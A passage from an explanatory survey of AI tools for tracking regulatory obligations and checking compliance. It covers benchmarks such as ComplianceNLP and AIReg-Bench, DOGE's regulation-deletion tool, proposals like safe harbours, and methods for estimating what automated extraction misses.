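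Tracking changes to obligations only works if the software pairs the right provisions. When gpt-5-mini rechecked 3,969 pairs flagged as being about different topics, it classified 1,501 (38%) as valid matches. A tool that wrongly splits such a pair would list one obligation as repealed and another as new, and staff would lose the link to the policy they had already written for the original obligation.

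### ComplianceNLP

*ComplianceNLP*, built by researchers at the University of Hong Kong and the company Stellaris AI, covers every step up to flagging gaps. Each night it downloads new documents from official US and EU sources and adds them to a graph of 12,847 provisions from US securities law, MiFID II (the EU's main law on investment services) and the Basel III standards. The graph's 34,219 links record, for example, which provisions amend, replace or cite others. An expert judged 94.7% of a sample of links correct, and the graph contained about 87% of the cross-references that two experts found by hand. Most of the missing cross-references give no article number.

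For each obligation, the extractor records the party, type of rule, action, condition and source provision. The system then scores how similar the obligation is to each clause of the company's policies, allowing for different names for the same thing, such as "credit institution" and "bank". If the highest-scoring clause is below a threshold, a small Llama 3 model compares that clause with the obligation and labels the pair as compliant, a partial gap or a full gap.

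In the published pseudocode, a clause that scores above the threshold never reaches the Llama model. The six-week clause in the example is worded almost exactly like the law and would probably score high, so the system could miss the gap.

Three compliance experts labelled the 8,742 training sentences and another 1,847 for testing, with high agreement (kappa 0.84). The test of gap detection used 423 pairs of obligations and policies from one financial institution, of which 210 were compliant, 128 partial gaps and 85 full gaps. *ComplianceNLP* scored an F1 of 87.7, against 84.2 for GPT-4o with RAG and 86.3 for Llama 3 70B, the larger model from which the researchers distilled their small one.

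The published recall for each label shows that the score of 87.7 is also the percentage of pairs the system labelled correctly, or about 371 of 423. GPT-4o's score would correspond to about 356 correct pairs. The system's lead of some 15 pairs over a 2024 model is weak evidence about how a specialised system would compare with current models. The average also doesn't show how the system did on the most serious cases, the full gaps. It missed 17 of the 85, often because the obligation was implicit or depended on a chain of cross-references.

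In that test, the system received obligations that people had extracted correctly. Its score fell to 83.4 when it had to use obligations it had extracted itself, on 150 unseen documents. Most of the drop came from marking the wrong start or end of a phrase. GPT-4o was not tested under these harder conditions, so its 84.2 is not a fair comparison with 83.4.

The researchers used a threshold of 0.6 for these tests but lowered it to 0.45 in practice to catch more gaps. The results at 0.45 are hard to reconcile with the description. If the system flags clauses that score below the threshold, lowering it should reduce false alarms, but they rose from 1.3 to 3.7 a day. The published recall at 0.45 also implies that about 93% of all labels were correct. At least one label would then need a precision of 93% or more, but the highest reported is 88.4%. The reported recall of 91.2% on full gaps is therefore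 doubtful.

The system also ran alongside the manual process at a financial institution from October 2025 to January 2026 and went through 9,847 regulatory updates. It flagged 1,243 potential gaps, and analysts confirmed 1,127 of them (90.7%). The manual process caught 47 gaps that the system missed, which gives the published recall of 96.0%, and missed 24 that the system found. The manual process therefore found 1,150 gaps, slightly more than the system did. Neither count includes gaps that both missed.

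The main gain was speed, with review time falling from 47 minutes per update to about 15. Total monthly cost was still 7% higher than for manual work alone because analysts continued to review everything the system produced. Connecting the system to the institution's existing compliance software, which had 847 categories, took about three months, as did developing the models.

### AIReg-Bench

Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, first released in October 2025 and revised in February 2026, tested whether models judge a company's documents the way legal experts do. Providers of high-risk AI systems must write technical documentation showing how they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies rarely publish it, so the researchers had gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, invent some:

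1. The model wrote an overview of a fictional AI system for one of eight uses, such as credit scoring or exam proctoring.
2. Given the overview and one article of the Act, it planned how the system would comply with that article or breach it.
3. It wrote an excerpt of technical documentation that followed the plan.

The five articles concern risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. There are 120 excerpts, three for each combination of use and article. The researchers steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. In early trials with shorter prompts, the breaches were too obvious.

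Six legal experts, a mix of law students, graduates and qualified lawyers, scored the excerpts, with three of them rating the probability that each excerpt complied with the article from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Their agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha 0.651). One expert tended to score much lower than the others and another much higher, and without those two alpha rises to 0.786. One excerpt about risk management in credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5.

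Ten models then did the same task with the same documents, and the researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three experts. They used a weighted form of kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{16}$$

$O_{ij}$ is how often the experts' median was $i$ and the model's score was $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen by chance. A four-point error counts sixteen times as much as a one-point error, so a model can have a high kappa despite many near misses. The table shows seven of the ten.

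| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as experts | Higher (more lenient) | Lower (stricter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

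Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed best with the experts, but its lead over GPT-5 is too small to mean much on 120 excerpts. Its score was within one point of the experts' median on all but seven excerpts. Of the ten models, five were stricter than the experts on average and five were more lenient. The two best models were slightly stricter, and o3 mini was by far the most lenient. For a company checking its own compliance, leniency is the worse fault because breaches that wrongly pass go uncorrected.

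Telling the model to be strict does not reliably fix the problem. Asking GPT-4o for harsh scores cut its average leniency from 0.46 points to 0.13, but also lowered its kappa from 0.775 to 0.722. Extra legal training didn't help either, as Saul-54B, a larger relative of the legal model in the *EURO-5K* test, reached a kappa of only 0.596. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

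### What synthetic documents can show

The benchmark is good evidence that a model assesses a few paragraphs about one article much as lawyers do. The experts also rated how realistic each excerpt was, with a median of 4 out of 5. The labels come from the experts' reading, not from the plan that gpt-4.1-mini followed, so an excerpt that failed to carry out its planned breach did not make the labels wrong.

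It is much weaker evidence about real files. The model that wrote the excerpts was given the article, so they probably cover the right topics in the Act's own vocabulary. Real engineers often write for other purposes, and the only sign of a gap may be that hundreds of pages never mention a topic. Practitioners told the researchers that real assessments involve long exchanges between lawyers, technical staff and regulators, which a single excerpt can't reproduce. Because the AI systems are fictional, nobody can check whether the documentation is true.

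In *ReCon*, Negi, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested eight small open models that need no special hardware on real company security policies. Three certified auditors supplied sets of policies and their own findings on whether each set covered the 93 controls in ISO 27002, an international security standard. The best model, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, agreed with the auditors on 80.65% of the 279 findings in its best configuration, compared with 61% for answering "conforms" every time.

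Granite's other published statistics are weaker. Its kappa of 0.528 and balanced accuracy of 75% (the average of its accuracy on conforming and non-conforming controls) together imply that it passed about 92% of the controls the auditors had passed, but also about 42% of those they had failed. The weaker models wrongly passed some controls because they mistook the text of the requirement, which was included in the prompt, for the company's policy. Gemma 3n, for example, cited a data-masking policy that did not exist. These are small models, so the results probably understate what stronger ones can do with real policies.

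### Verdicts that stay the same when the rule changes

A model can also reach the right verdict without using the rule. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave models a case and a rule from one of 20 areas, including data protection and finance, and asked whether the case complied. They then deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another area, or reversed it by turning each "must" and "shall" into its opposite. Four general-purpose open models were right 90% to 92% of the time with the correct rule. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, changed its verdict in only 6.1% of cases when the rule was deleted, 9.5% when it was swapped and 8.4% when it was reversed.

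Part of the explanation is that many cases were easy. A reader hardly needs the statute to judge a firm that sold customers' data without asking. The reversed rules must often have been absurd, so a model that stuck to common sense was not necessarily wrong. In cases where deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, the models' verdicts followed the rule closely. The test did not include any frontier models.

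The result still matters for tracking, because an amendment changes the rule but not the company's conduct. A model that judges mainly from the description of the conduct would keep giving the old verdict. Similarly, in *AIReg-Bench*, GPT-4o's kappa fell only from 0.775 to 0.654 when the researchers withheld the text of the Act.

### Judging evidence of conduct

A policy document shows what a company intends to do, but a tool needs records such as filings, logs and dated letters to judge whether the company met an obligation. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) sets out a procedure that first separates obligations already due from those that are not, then looks for a record that satisfies each one that is due. A missing record is ambiguous, so it counts against the company only if there is reason to think the tool has access to all the relevant records. If the list of obligations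 may be incomplete, the verdict is "unknown", even when every listed obligation has a record.

By that standard, most reports to Congress missing from GovInfo would count as "unknown". A tool working from an automatically extracted list could rarely classify a company as fully compliant, because it is so hard to show that the list is complete.

A program can compare deadlines once someone has written the rule correctly. In *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), a model translates provisions into code, which the system runs on the facts of a case. The code caught a timing violation that a language model had missed when it judged the case directly. The translation is prone to errors, so it needs the same checking as an obligation record.

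Other systems use a language model only where the evidence is unclear. In *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which looks for gaps in compliance with the AI Act, fixed rules settled 68% of the test cases without error, and a language model handled the rest. The overall F1 was 0.831. If F1 behaved like accuracy, the model would have been right on only about 47% of the ambiguous cases, since $0.68 + 0.32 \times 0.47 \approx 0.83$. This rough estimate suggests that most of the score comes from the cases the rules settled.

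The same approach works for a company's own rules. The system in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) extracts rules from a bank's lending policies and checks corporate loan applications for policy exceptions, missing information and possible violations.

### Answering questions about the rules

Many compliance tools also answer staff questions, and the main test set for this is ObliQA, which *RIRAG* introduced. It has 27,869 questions on 40 documents from Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own rulebooks, according to *A Hybrid Approach to Information Retrieval and Answer Generation for Regulatory Texts* (2025). The system must find the relevant passages and write an answer that covers every obligation in them. *RIRAG* (2024) also proposed a score for the answers, RePASs:

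$$\text{RePASs} = \frac{E - C + O + 1}{3}$$

$E$ measures how well the passages support the answer, $C$ measures how far they contradict it, and $O$ is the share of the passages' obligations that the answer covers. An answer can score high without answering the question. One that copies a single true sentence and covers no obligations gets $(E - C + O + 1)/3 = (1 - 0 + 0 + 1)/3 \approx 0.67$. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos, 2024) reports a score of 0.947 for answers made by joining the obligation sentences from the retrieved passages, whether or not those sentences answered the question. Human experts scored 0.859.

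Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They rebuilt the data so that no document appeared in both training and test questions, then trained a search step that put the right passage in its top ten results 77% of the time, up from 26% for the model they started with. Yet Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 0.657 without passages and 0.668 with them, even though its unaided answers cited nothing and misstated obligations. Only the coverage part of the score differed clearly, rising from 0.169 without passages to 0.301 with them.

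Newer models do much better on a stricter test. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) wrote 110 questions about the AI Act, each with a checklist of points that a correct answer must contain. GPT-5.5, released in the second quarter of 2026, covered every point on 89.4% of the questions when it had a basic search step. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, marked the answers, and a human reviewer agreed with it on all 50 judgements sampled.

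Five specialised assistants took the same test, and only two beat the general-purpose systems overall. The overall score covers speed, brevity and citation precision as well as correctness, and those two assistants' biggest gains came from shorter answers with fewer unnecessary citations. On correctness alone, the best specialised assistant scored 90.3%, a lead of about one question.

The remaining errors often involved the same difficulties as extraction. One question was about a contractor that adapts an AI system and puts it into service under its own brand, which gives it the duties of both provider and deployer. According to 39 of 48 judgements across all the systems, the answer left out one set of duties. Another question was about when a deployer must report a risk, and according to 30 of 48 judgements, the answer omitted how serious the risk has to be.

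The answer key is based on the law as of 1 May 2026, but testing continued until mid-August, after the amendment that postponed the Act's high-risk rules had entered into force. One question is about how the Act treats high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, the original start date for many of those rules. An assistant that used the amended Act could have lost marks for an answer that was correct when it was given.

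## Risks of relying on automated tracking, and checks that reduce them

A row in a compliance list is useful only if all its fields are right, and many rows can contain an error even when each field scores well. Across the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act, Dal Pont and colleagues reported accuracies of 0.90 for the assignee, 0.91 for the action and 0.70 for the pre-conditions. They did not report how many records had all three right, but the scores imply a share between 51% and 70%.

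If no record had more than one of these errors, the 10%, 9% and 30% error rates would add up to 49%, leaving 51% of records correct. If every record with a wrong assignee or action also had a wrong pre-condition, 70% would be correct. If errors in the three fields were independent, $0.90 \times 0.91 \times 0.70$, or about 57%, would be correct.

| | AI Act | DSA | GDPR | All three laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
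| Assignee right | above 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Action right | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Pre-conditions right | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| All three right, lowest possible | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| All three right, if errors are independent | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| All three right, highest possible | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

These figures exclude deadlines, which the Bologna scheme counts under "specifications", a field that scored 0.75 overall. Multiplying the 57% by 0.75 would lower it to about 43%, but nobody knows how much of the 0.75 reflects deadlines.

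The scoring was also strict, since a field counted as wrong if the two experts disagreed about it. Of the 104 records, both experts rejected the assignee in one, the pre-conditions in four and the action in none. If a third expert had sided with the model in every dispute, at least 95% of records would have had all three fields right. So 57% is more like the share of records that two lawyers would both accept outright. In the survey of federal crimes, where Surani and colleagues did check whole records, the same model got all three fields right in 76%. A stronger model would probably do better on both.

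### Errors that raise no alert

A careful reviewer can correct any wrong entry in a list of obligations by checking it against the law. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, calls such mistakes errors of commission. Errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent missing from a brief, are harder to catch because nothing in the output points to them. Williams concludes that the only way to find them is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. A company may not learn that its list is missing a duty until the regulator writes to it.

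Some wrong rows, such as a duty listed under the wrong party or an exception recorded only in part, do the same damage as missing ones. Checking the rows still catches these errors, but only if someone checks every row, including those that seem to concern other people.

Stale rows are hard to spot because they cite a real provision and may quote an old version of it word for word. Rescinded orders and the AI Act's moved dates both produce such rows. Models also reproduce old law from their training data. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 cases in Indian contract law, where an amendment had shifted specific performance (a court order to carry out a contract) from the judge's discretion towards enforcement by statute. Meta AI was confidently wrong in 19 cases (31.7%), often because it applied the rule from before the amendment,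 and its stated confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10. Perplexity was confidently wrong in nine cases and ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, in four. Checking only the rows that a model rates as doubtful would let many stale ones through.

### How well reviewers catch mistakes

Most official guidance relies on people to catch errors. The American Bar Association tells lawyers to verify AI output in proportion to the tool and the task. A model rule that New York judges may adopt, in effect since June 2026, requires users to "carefully review" AI-assisted filings. According to Williams, judging whether review works requires measuring both the share of correct output that reviewers accept and the share of incorrect output that they catch. Researchers have measured both for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics. No controlled trial seems to have done so for people checking a list of extracted obligations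 or legal documents with known errors.

The nearest evidence is indirect. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), which compares how language models and human judges decide legal cases, cites an earlier experiment in which AI tools raised the productivity of upper-level law students by about 30% to over 100%, depending on the task. Higher productivity doesn't show that the students caught mistakes. Williams cites a "verification-value paradox", in which the time a tool saves is spent checking its output, often leaving little net benefit. A reviewer under pressure to keep the time savings will check less.

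A written policy is not enough to ensure that people check AI output. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case of 2026, a law firm required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, and one of them filed documents with invented material anyway. A public database has logged more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucinations in legal work. It includes only errors that somebody noticed, and an invented case is about the easiest error to notice because a search for it finds nothing. An "unless" missing from an extracted obligation is much harder to notice, and probably harder still when the previous 50 rows were all correct, as is normal with a good model.

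A company can test its reviewers with little effort by planting 20 false rows in the list before a review and counting how many the reviewer corrects. If the reviewer corrects 15, the catch rate is about 75%, and roughly a quarter of the real errors of the same kind have probably survived. Deleting 20 correct rows tests whether the reviewer notices omissions, and a reviewer who reads only the list will notice almost none of the missing rows.

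### A tool for deleting regulations

The US government has already used a model for a closely related task, judging whether a statute requires a given section of a regulation. The tool came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit. In July 2025 The Washington Post, excerpted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*, described a plan to run it on about 200,000 federal regulations and mark roughly 100,000 for removal. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* added that it had already helped to decide on 1,083 sections at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks, more than 100 every working day. Marcus reported in The Independent that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was using it too.

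The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations* reports that one HUD employee told the Post the tool had made several errors, including a couple where it treated language as outside the statute. A HUD spokesperson replied that the aim was to add to staff judgement, not replace it. The White House told Fox Business that the work was at an early stage and that it had approved "no single plan", according to *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*.

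HUD records that the advocacy group Democracy Forward later obtained under freedom of information law show how the review worked. The group is cautious about identifying the tool that some of the emails refer to, but one file, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), contains the reviewers' guide. Staff received a spreadsheet with one section of a regulation per row. The tool had entered YES or NO under "Statutorily Required", and staff could agree, disagree or exclude the section from the exercise.

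A NO answer means that no statute requires the section, so to be right, the model has to consider every statute that might. If its search misses one, it still answers NO, and that answer looks the same as a correct one. In a compliance list, this omission would leave a gap, but here it leads to a recommendation to delete a rule.

The instructions also made this kind of error easy to let through. They described the proposed eliminations as "the default case". Staff had to write about three or four sentences to justify keeping a section that the tool proposed deleting, but only one to delete a section that it would have kept. Staff who were unsure or had many rows left to review therefore had good reason to agree with the tool.

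DOGE left the final decisions to HUD's policy staff and lawyers, and repeatedly told them so, but it also promised to cut rulemaking time by more than 90%. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee called that estimate's assumptions about reviewing public comments "wildly incorrect". The same person doubted that a model could apply one of the guide's criteria, *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court ruling that courts must judge for themselves whether an agency stayed within its statute.

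Other criteria for deleting a rule, such as high costs for private parties, do not depend on whether a statute requires the rule. One covers sections that merely restate a statute. Deleting such a section would leave the duty in force, since the statute still imposes it, but a company that compiles its obligations from regulations alone would drop the duty from its list.

There is little evidence of actual harm. The public complaint about errors comes from one unnamed employee, and the number of rows that person checked was not reported. FedScoop could not establish whether HUD had rescinded any rule on the tool's advice, and HUD did not answer its questions. The spreadsheets would show how often staff overruled the tool, but neither HUD nor DOGE appears to have published that figure, and it would understate the tool's errors if staff agreed by default. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role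 in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, is more broadly concerned that agencies will find AI-assisted decisions harder to explain and defend.

### Automating compliance with AI laws

AI companies now have many legal duties, and several groups want models to handle them. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, 2026) presents TERE4AI, a tool that works out a system's risk level under the AI Act from its documentation, then writes requirements for that system, each with citations to the Act. This is more useful than a general list, but it depends heavily on getting the risk level right. If the tool wrongly puts a system below the high-risk level, the company gets a short list of accurate, well-cited requirements and no sign that others are missing.

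*From Obligation to Specification* (2026) proposes a loop of AI agents that would map obligations to a project's requirements, check that nothing is left uncovered and collect the evidence. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that manual compliance cannot keep up with the scale of AI systems and how fast they change. Companies already sell automated compliance services. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, cites Quorum for monitoring legal changes and Norm AI for turning legal requirements into internal procedures, and advises scepticism about vendors' claims.

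O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they disagree about how much to regulate AI, make the case for automation mainly on cost. They cite estimates that the average US firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks and that initial compliance with California's 2018 privacy act would cost $55 billion, the latter from the state itself. Automation can also improve coverage, since STARA found every known San Francisco commission and the two city employees missed some. Human compliance also has errors, and LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* points out that companies already commonly send regulators inaccurate or outdated data.

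In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, expects compliance costs to end up close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more to remain, because a model cannot guard a data centre, replace human testers where a law requires them, or shorten a waiting period.

They propose two ways for AI laws to take advantage of automation. One is an "automatability trigger", under which a law takes effect only once a tool can automate compliance cheaply and accurately. Their example is a ban on the unauthorised export of AI models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The ban would start after the Commerce Secretary found a tool that could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives. (The figures are placeholders for legislators to change.)

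O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous capability could arrive before the tool does, in which case the law would start too late. They also expect the cost savings to be hard to measure. The error rate may be even harder to measure. A tool that misses 1% of dangerous models would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 300 in a test ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$), so a regulator would need to see it catch about 300 without a miss to be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. There are unlikely to be 300 such models to test on. Obligations are more plentiful, but existing tests are still too small. GPT-5 missed none of the roughly 135 clauses in the AI Act that contain requirements, which shows only that its miss rate on such text is probably below 2.2%.

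The other proposal is a safe harbour. A company that properly used an approved tool would get fewer inspections, or would be presumed to have complied unless the regulator showed otherwise. O'Keefe and Frazier compare this to the AI Act's codes of practice, which companies may rely on to show compliance. They would withhold protection from a company that misled the tool, and would want regulators to be confident that the tool works in practice.

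An honest company could fully comply with such a rule and still breach the law because the tool had never listed the duty. The presumption would then protect the company and leave the people the duty was meant to protect worse off. That may be fair if the tool misses less than the company's own staff would. Showing that requires measuring the tool's miss rate on real legal texts. The best models' good scores on *AIReg-Bench* by Marino and colleagues don't provide that rate, because the benchmark's documents are synthetic and each tests a single article.

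Courts and bar associations in New York have been more cautious about lawyers' own use of AI. The court system's interim policy treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research by its judges and staff. The state bar acknowledges that no independent benchmarks exist but still tells lawyers to check that their tools are reliable. Williams objects that such rules rely on training, checklists and sign-offs instead of evidence of reliability, and leave testing to the people least able to do it.

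### What each check catches and misses

The easiest check on a model's list of obligations is to verify the citations. Each entry should include the provision number and the exact words that impose the duty, so that a program can confirm that those words appear in the current official text. This removes invented duties and many outdated ones. Programs are much worse at judging whether the quoted words support the entry. Williams describes a benchmark that tested how well automated checkers found errors planted in the citations of legal briefs. They reliably found nonexistent cases but not misrepresented content, and the checker that found the most errors (83%) flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

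A person therefore has to check each row against its provision. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) suggests spending the most time on narrow exceptions, duties that a party breaches by doing nothing, and rules that depend on a party's role. These still needed human checking after AI agents translated GDPR rules into code. The translations were most reliable where the law stated explicit trigger conditions. Even a reviewer who checks all 500 rows perfectly won't find the missing obligations, except any they happen to notice in the nearby text.

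The assignee needs a separate review wherever the sentence does not name one, which covers most passive sentences, requirements on things and sentences that begin with "they". The reviewer should read the sentence and the surrounding law without seeing the model's answer, write down who must act, and only then compare, because seeing the answer first makes it too easy to agree with it. The model's own label for where it found the assignee can help select these rows, but it was right for only 88% of records in the Bologna test, so a grammatical search for passives should run alongside it. This check will miss an active sentence whose named party has a wider meaning under a definition elsewhere, because that row will not be selected for review.

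Repeating the extraction several times shows which rows change between runs. *Silicon Formalism* cites a study in which some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the legal questions when asked them repeatedly, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. But a system can also repeat the same mistake across runs, as Command R+ did in the MITRE test.

Comparing two different methods is more informative, since it also gives an estimate of what both missed. When *ComplianceNLP* ran alongside a financial institution's manual process, 1,103 gaps turned up in both, 47 only in the manual process and 24 only in the system. If the two missed things independently, the number that neither found would be about

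$$\frac{47 \times 24}{1{,}103} \approx 1$$

Ecologists use this estimate to count animals from two rounds of trapping. It is almost certainly too low here, because implicit obligations are hard for both software and people to find.

Using a second model as the judge is a weaker check. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded answers that models had written for a Polish legal qualifying exam. It gave much higher marks than the human examiners, largely overlooked the legal weaknesses they had found, and barely separated good answers from poor ones. A current model would probably grade better, but two models that misread a clause in the same way will still agree.

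Only reading the rejected text tests for missed obligations directly. Someone draws sentences at random from the 10,000 and reads each one in context. If a reader finds no obligation among $n$ sentences, the highest miss rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Sentences read, none an obligation | Highest plausible miss rate | Obligations possibly missed in 10,000 | Lowest plausible recall, if all 500 rows are correct |
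|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 94% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 98% |

A sample of 300 rejected passages can contain no missed obligations even when the list lacks one obligation in six. Reviewers can find misses sooner by separating the text rejected by the keyword filter from the text rejected by the model. In the California test of STARA, the model missed about four times as many reports as the keyword filter did, so the sentences the model rejected deserve heavier sampling.

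Lawyers already rely on this kind of evidence. In technology-assisted review, software sorts the documents in a lawsuit into relevant and irrelevant, and US courts have accepted it for over a decade because the parties can measure its recall on samples. Williams argues that the method does not carry over to documents that a model writes, since each is unique. But it does work for rejected sentences, which are a fixed set that a person can label one by one. Courts tolerate a small miss rate in document review, but a regulator need not excuse a missed filing, even if it is the only one.

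A sample can also mislead because its reader may overlook obligations, as the attorneys behind LaborBench's answer key did. If the reader would recognise only three obligations in four, finding no misses in a sample of 300 is compatible with about 133 misses overall instead of 100. A fragment such as the 39-word paragraph in the foreign-aid statute does not look like an obligation without its lead-in. Sampling also cannot reveal duties in a law or annex that nobody gave to the model.

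The definition of an obligation also affects what a check can catch. Koniaris and colleagues instructed Llama to leave out preparatory documents, such as a duty to "submit a monitoring plan". A reader who applies the same definition to the rejected sentences will also miss that duty, although a company that has to submit the plan would want it on the list.

The checks take about 30 hours, at two minutes for each of the 500 citations, five minutes for each of 100 doubtful assignees and one minute for each sentence in a sample of 300 rejected ones. Reading all 10,000 rejected sentences at one minute each would take about 167 hours. If the sample contains a missed obligation, the reviewer should, as well as adding the missing row, work out why the model rejected it, change the filter or the prompt, and run the extraction again. The reviewer should then draw a fresh sample, because the old one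 can no longer give a fair estimate of what is still missing.
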